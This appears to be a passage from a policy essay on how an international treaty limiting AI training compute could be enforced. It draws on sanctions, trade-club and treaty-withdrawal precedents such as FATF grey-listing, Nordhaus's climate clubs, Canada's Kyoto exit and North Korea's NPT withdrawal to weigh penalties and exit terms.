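The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, can hurt a country without a formal embargo by adding it to the "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Banks then become more cautious about that country. The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that a listing cut the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its gross domestic product.

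Certification has the same political weakness as the Executive Council, because someone must vote to withdraw a certificate from a powerful country. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but by late 2025 it had not put Russia on its blacklist, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Customs officers can't tell whether engineers used a forbidden model to design a car, so a ban on chips and online AI services would be much easier to enforce than one on all goods made with AI. Trager and colleagues limited their proposal to civilian AI, so it wouldn't cover a secret government cluster.

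Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) relies more on rewards. It is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and work together to keep the means of building it from countries that refused to do the same. MIRI's proposed treaty would similarly offer members access to the coalition's computing clusters and give poorer countries technical help, while members would ban imports of AI services from non-members.

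Withholding a benefit is often easier than imposing a sanction, because the members only have to stop providing something. But it has little effect on a state with plenty of its own chips, and it most hurts the poorer countries that are least able to train a dangerous model. O'Keefe's plan also starts with the United States and its allies. If China stayed out, the club could slow China's chip purchases but could not threaten to expel it.

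The economist William Nordhaus modelled a broader trade penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would each set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without a tariff, no sizeable club was stable in his model of 15 regions, because each region preferred to let the others pay for cutting emissions. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in most regions. At $100 a tonne, even a 10 per cent tariff could not keep every region in the club.

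Small tariffs can meet Barrett's condition because they may benefit the countries that impose them. They raise revenue and can push foreign sellers to lower their prices. However, Nordhaus assumed that non-members would not retaliate, which looks optimistic after the events of 2025. He also recognised that trade law would have to change to allow the tariffs.

The result for $100 a tonne is the most relevant to AI, because a strict training ceiling also requires a large sacrifice. Suppose a state exports $200 billion of goods a year to the club. A 5 per cent tariff would cost it at most $10 billion a year, and less if buyers paid part of it. That is more than the $3 billion the state might expect from one forbidden model, but far less than a government might pay for a decisive lead. A tariff on non-members is also better at getting states to join than at stopping secret cheating, because a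 state that hides its cluster remains a member until someone finds it.

### Leaving before the penalty

A state can sometimes escape a penalty by leaving the treaty. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, Canada promised to bring its average greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. By 2010 its emissions were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30 per cent of that shortfall. In December 2011 Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that the country would withdraw from the protocol, saying that buying enough credits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

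Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the commitment period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty. Under any treaty that applies penalties in a later period, members facing a penalty have the same reason to withdraw first.

North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was more dangerous. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one more day had to pass. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council that February. The Council imposed no sanctions until after the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006, and those sanctions did not end its nuclear programme.

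Article XV of the MIRI draft lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During the 12-month notice period, however, the state must send its covered clusters and chip-making equipment to places the Council approves, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge finding no clear precedent for such demanding exit terms.

The 12 months before a withdrawal takes effect protect other states only if inspectors stay. A state that expelled them on the first day could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips in that time. A state willing to do that would also refuse to hand over its hardware, and the other parties would again have only sanctions or force. It is even harder to imagine the United States or China shipping its data centres abroad because it wanted to leave a treaty.

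Some safeguards don't require the withdrawing country to cooperate. Scher and colleagues suggest placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize it if the owner withdrew. Exporters could also keep the right to take back chips they sold, as the United States does with nuclear material in its civilian nuclear agreements. The buyer might still refuse to return them, but the exporter would have a clear legal claim and grounds for ending repairs and software support.

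Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal normally doesn't affect rights and duties that arose before it took effect, which helps with past breaches. A compute treaty should go further and specify that a penalty continues after the violator leaves, and that no withdrawal takes effect while inspectors are investigating a complaint. The investigation would need a time limit, because otherwise rivals could prevent a state from leaving by filing one complaint after another.

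Stricter exit terms also make states more reluctant to join. A government unsure whether its rivals will keep their promises may sign a treaty it can leave in a year but reject one under which it would have to surrender all its advanced chips on leaving. The largest AI powers would probably demand the easiest terms, because they have the most hardware to lose and can most easily refuse to join. One compromise would be to require only a notice period at first and add the surrender of hardware once several years of inspections had given members more reason to trust one another.
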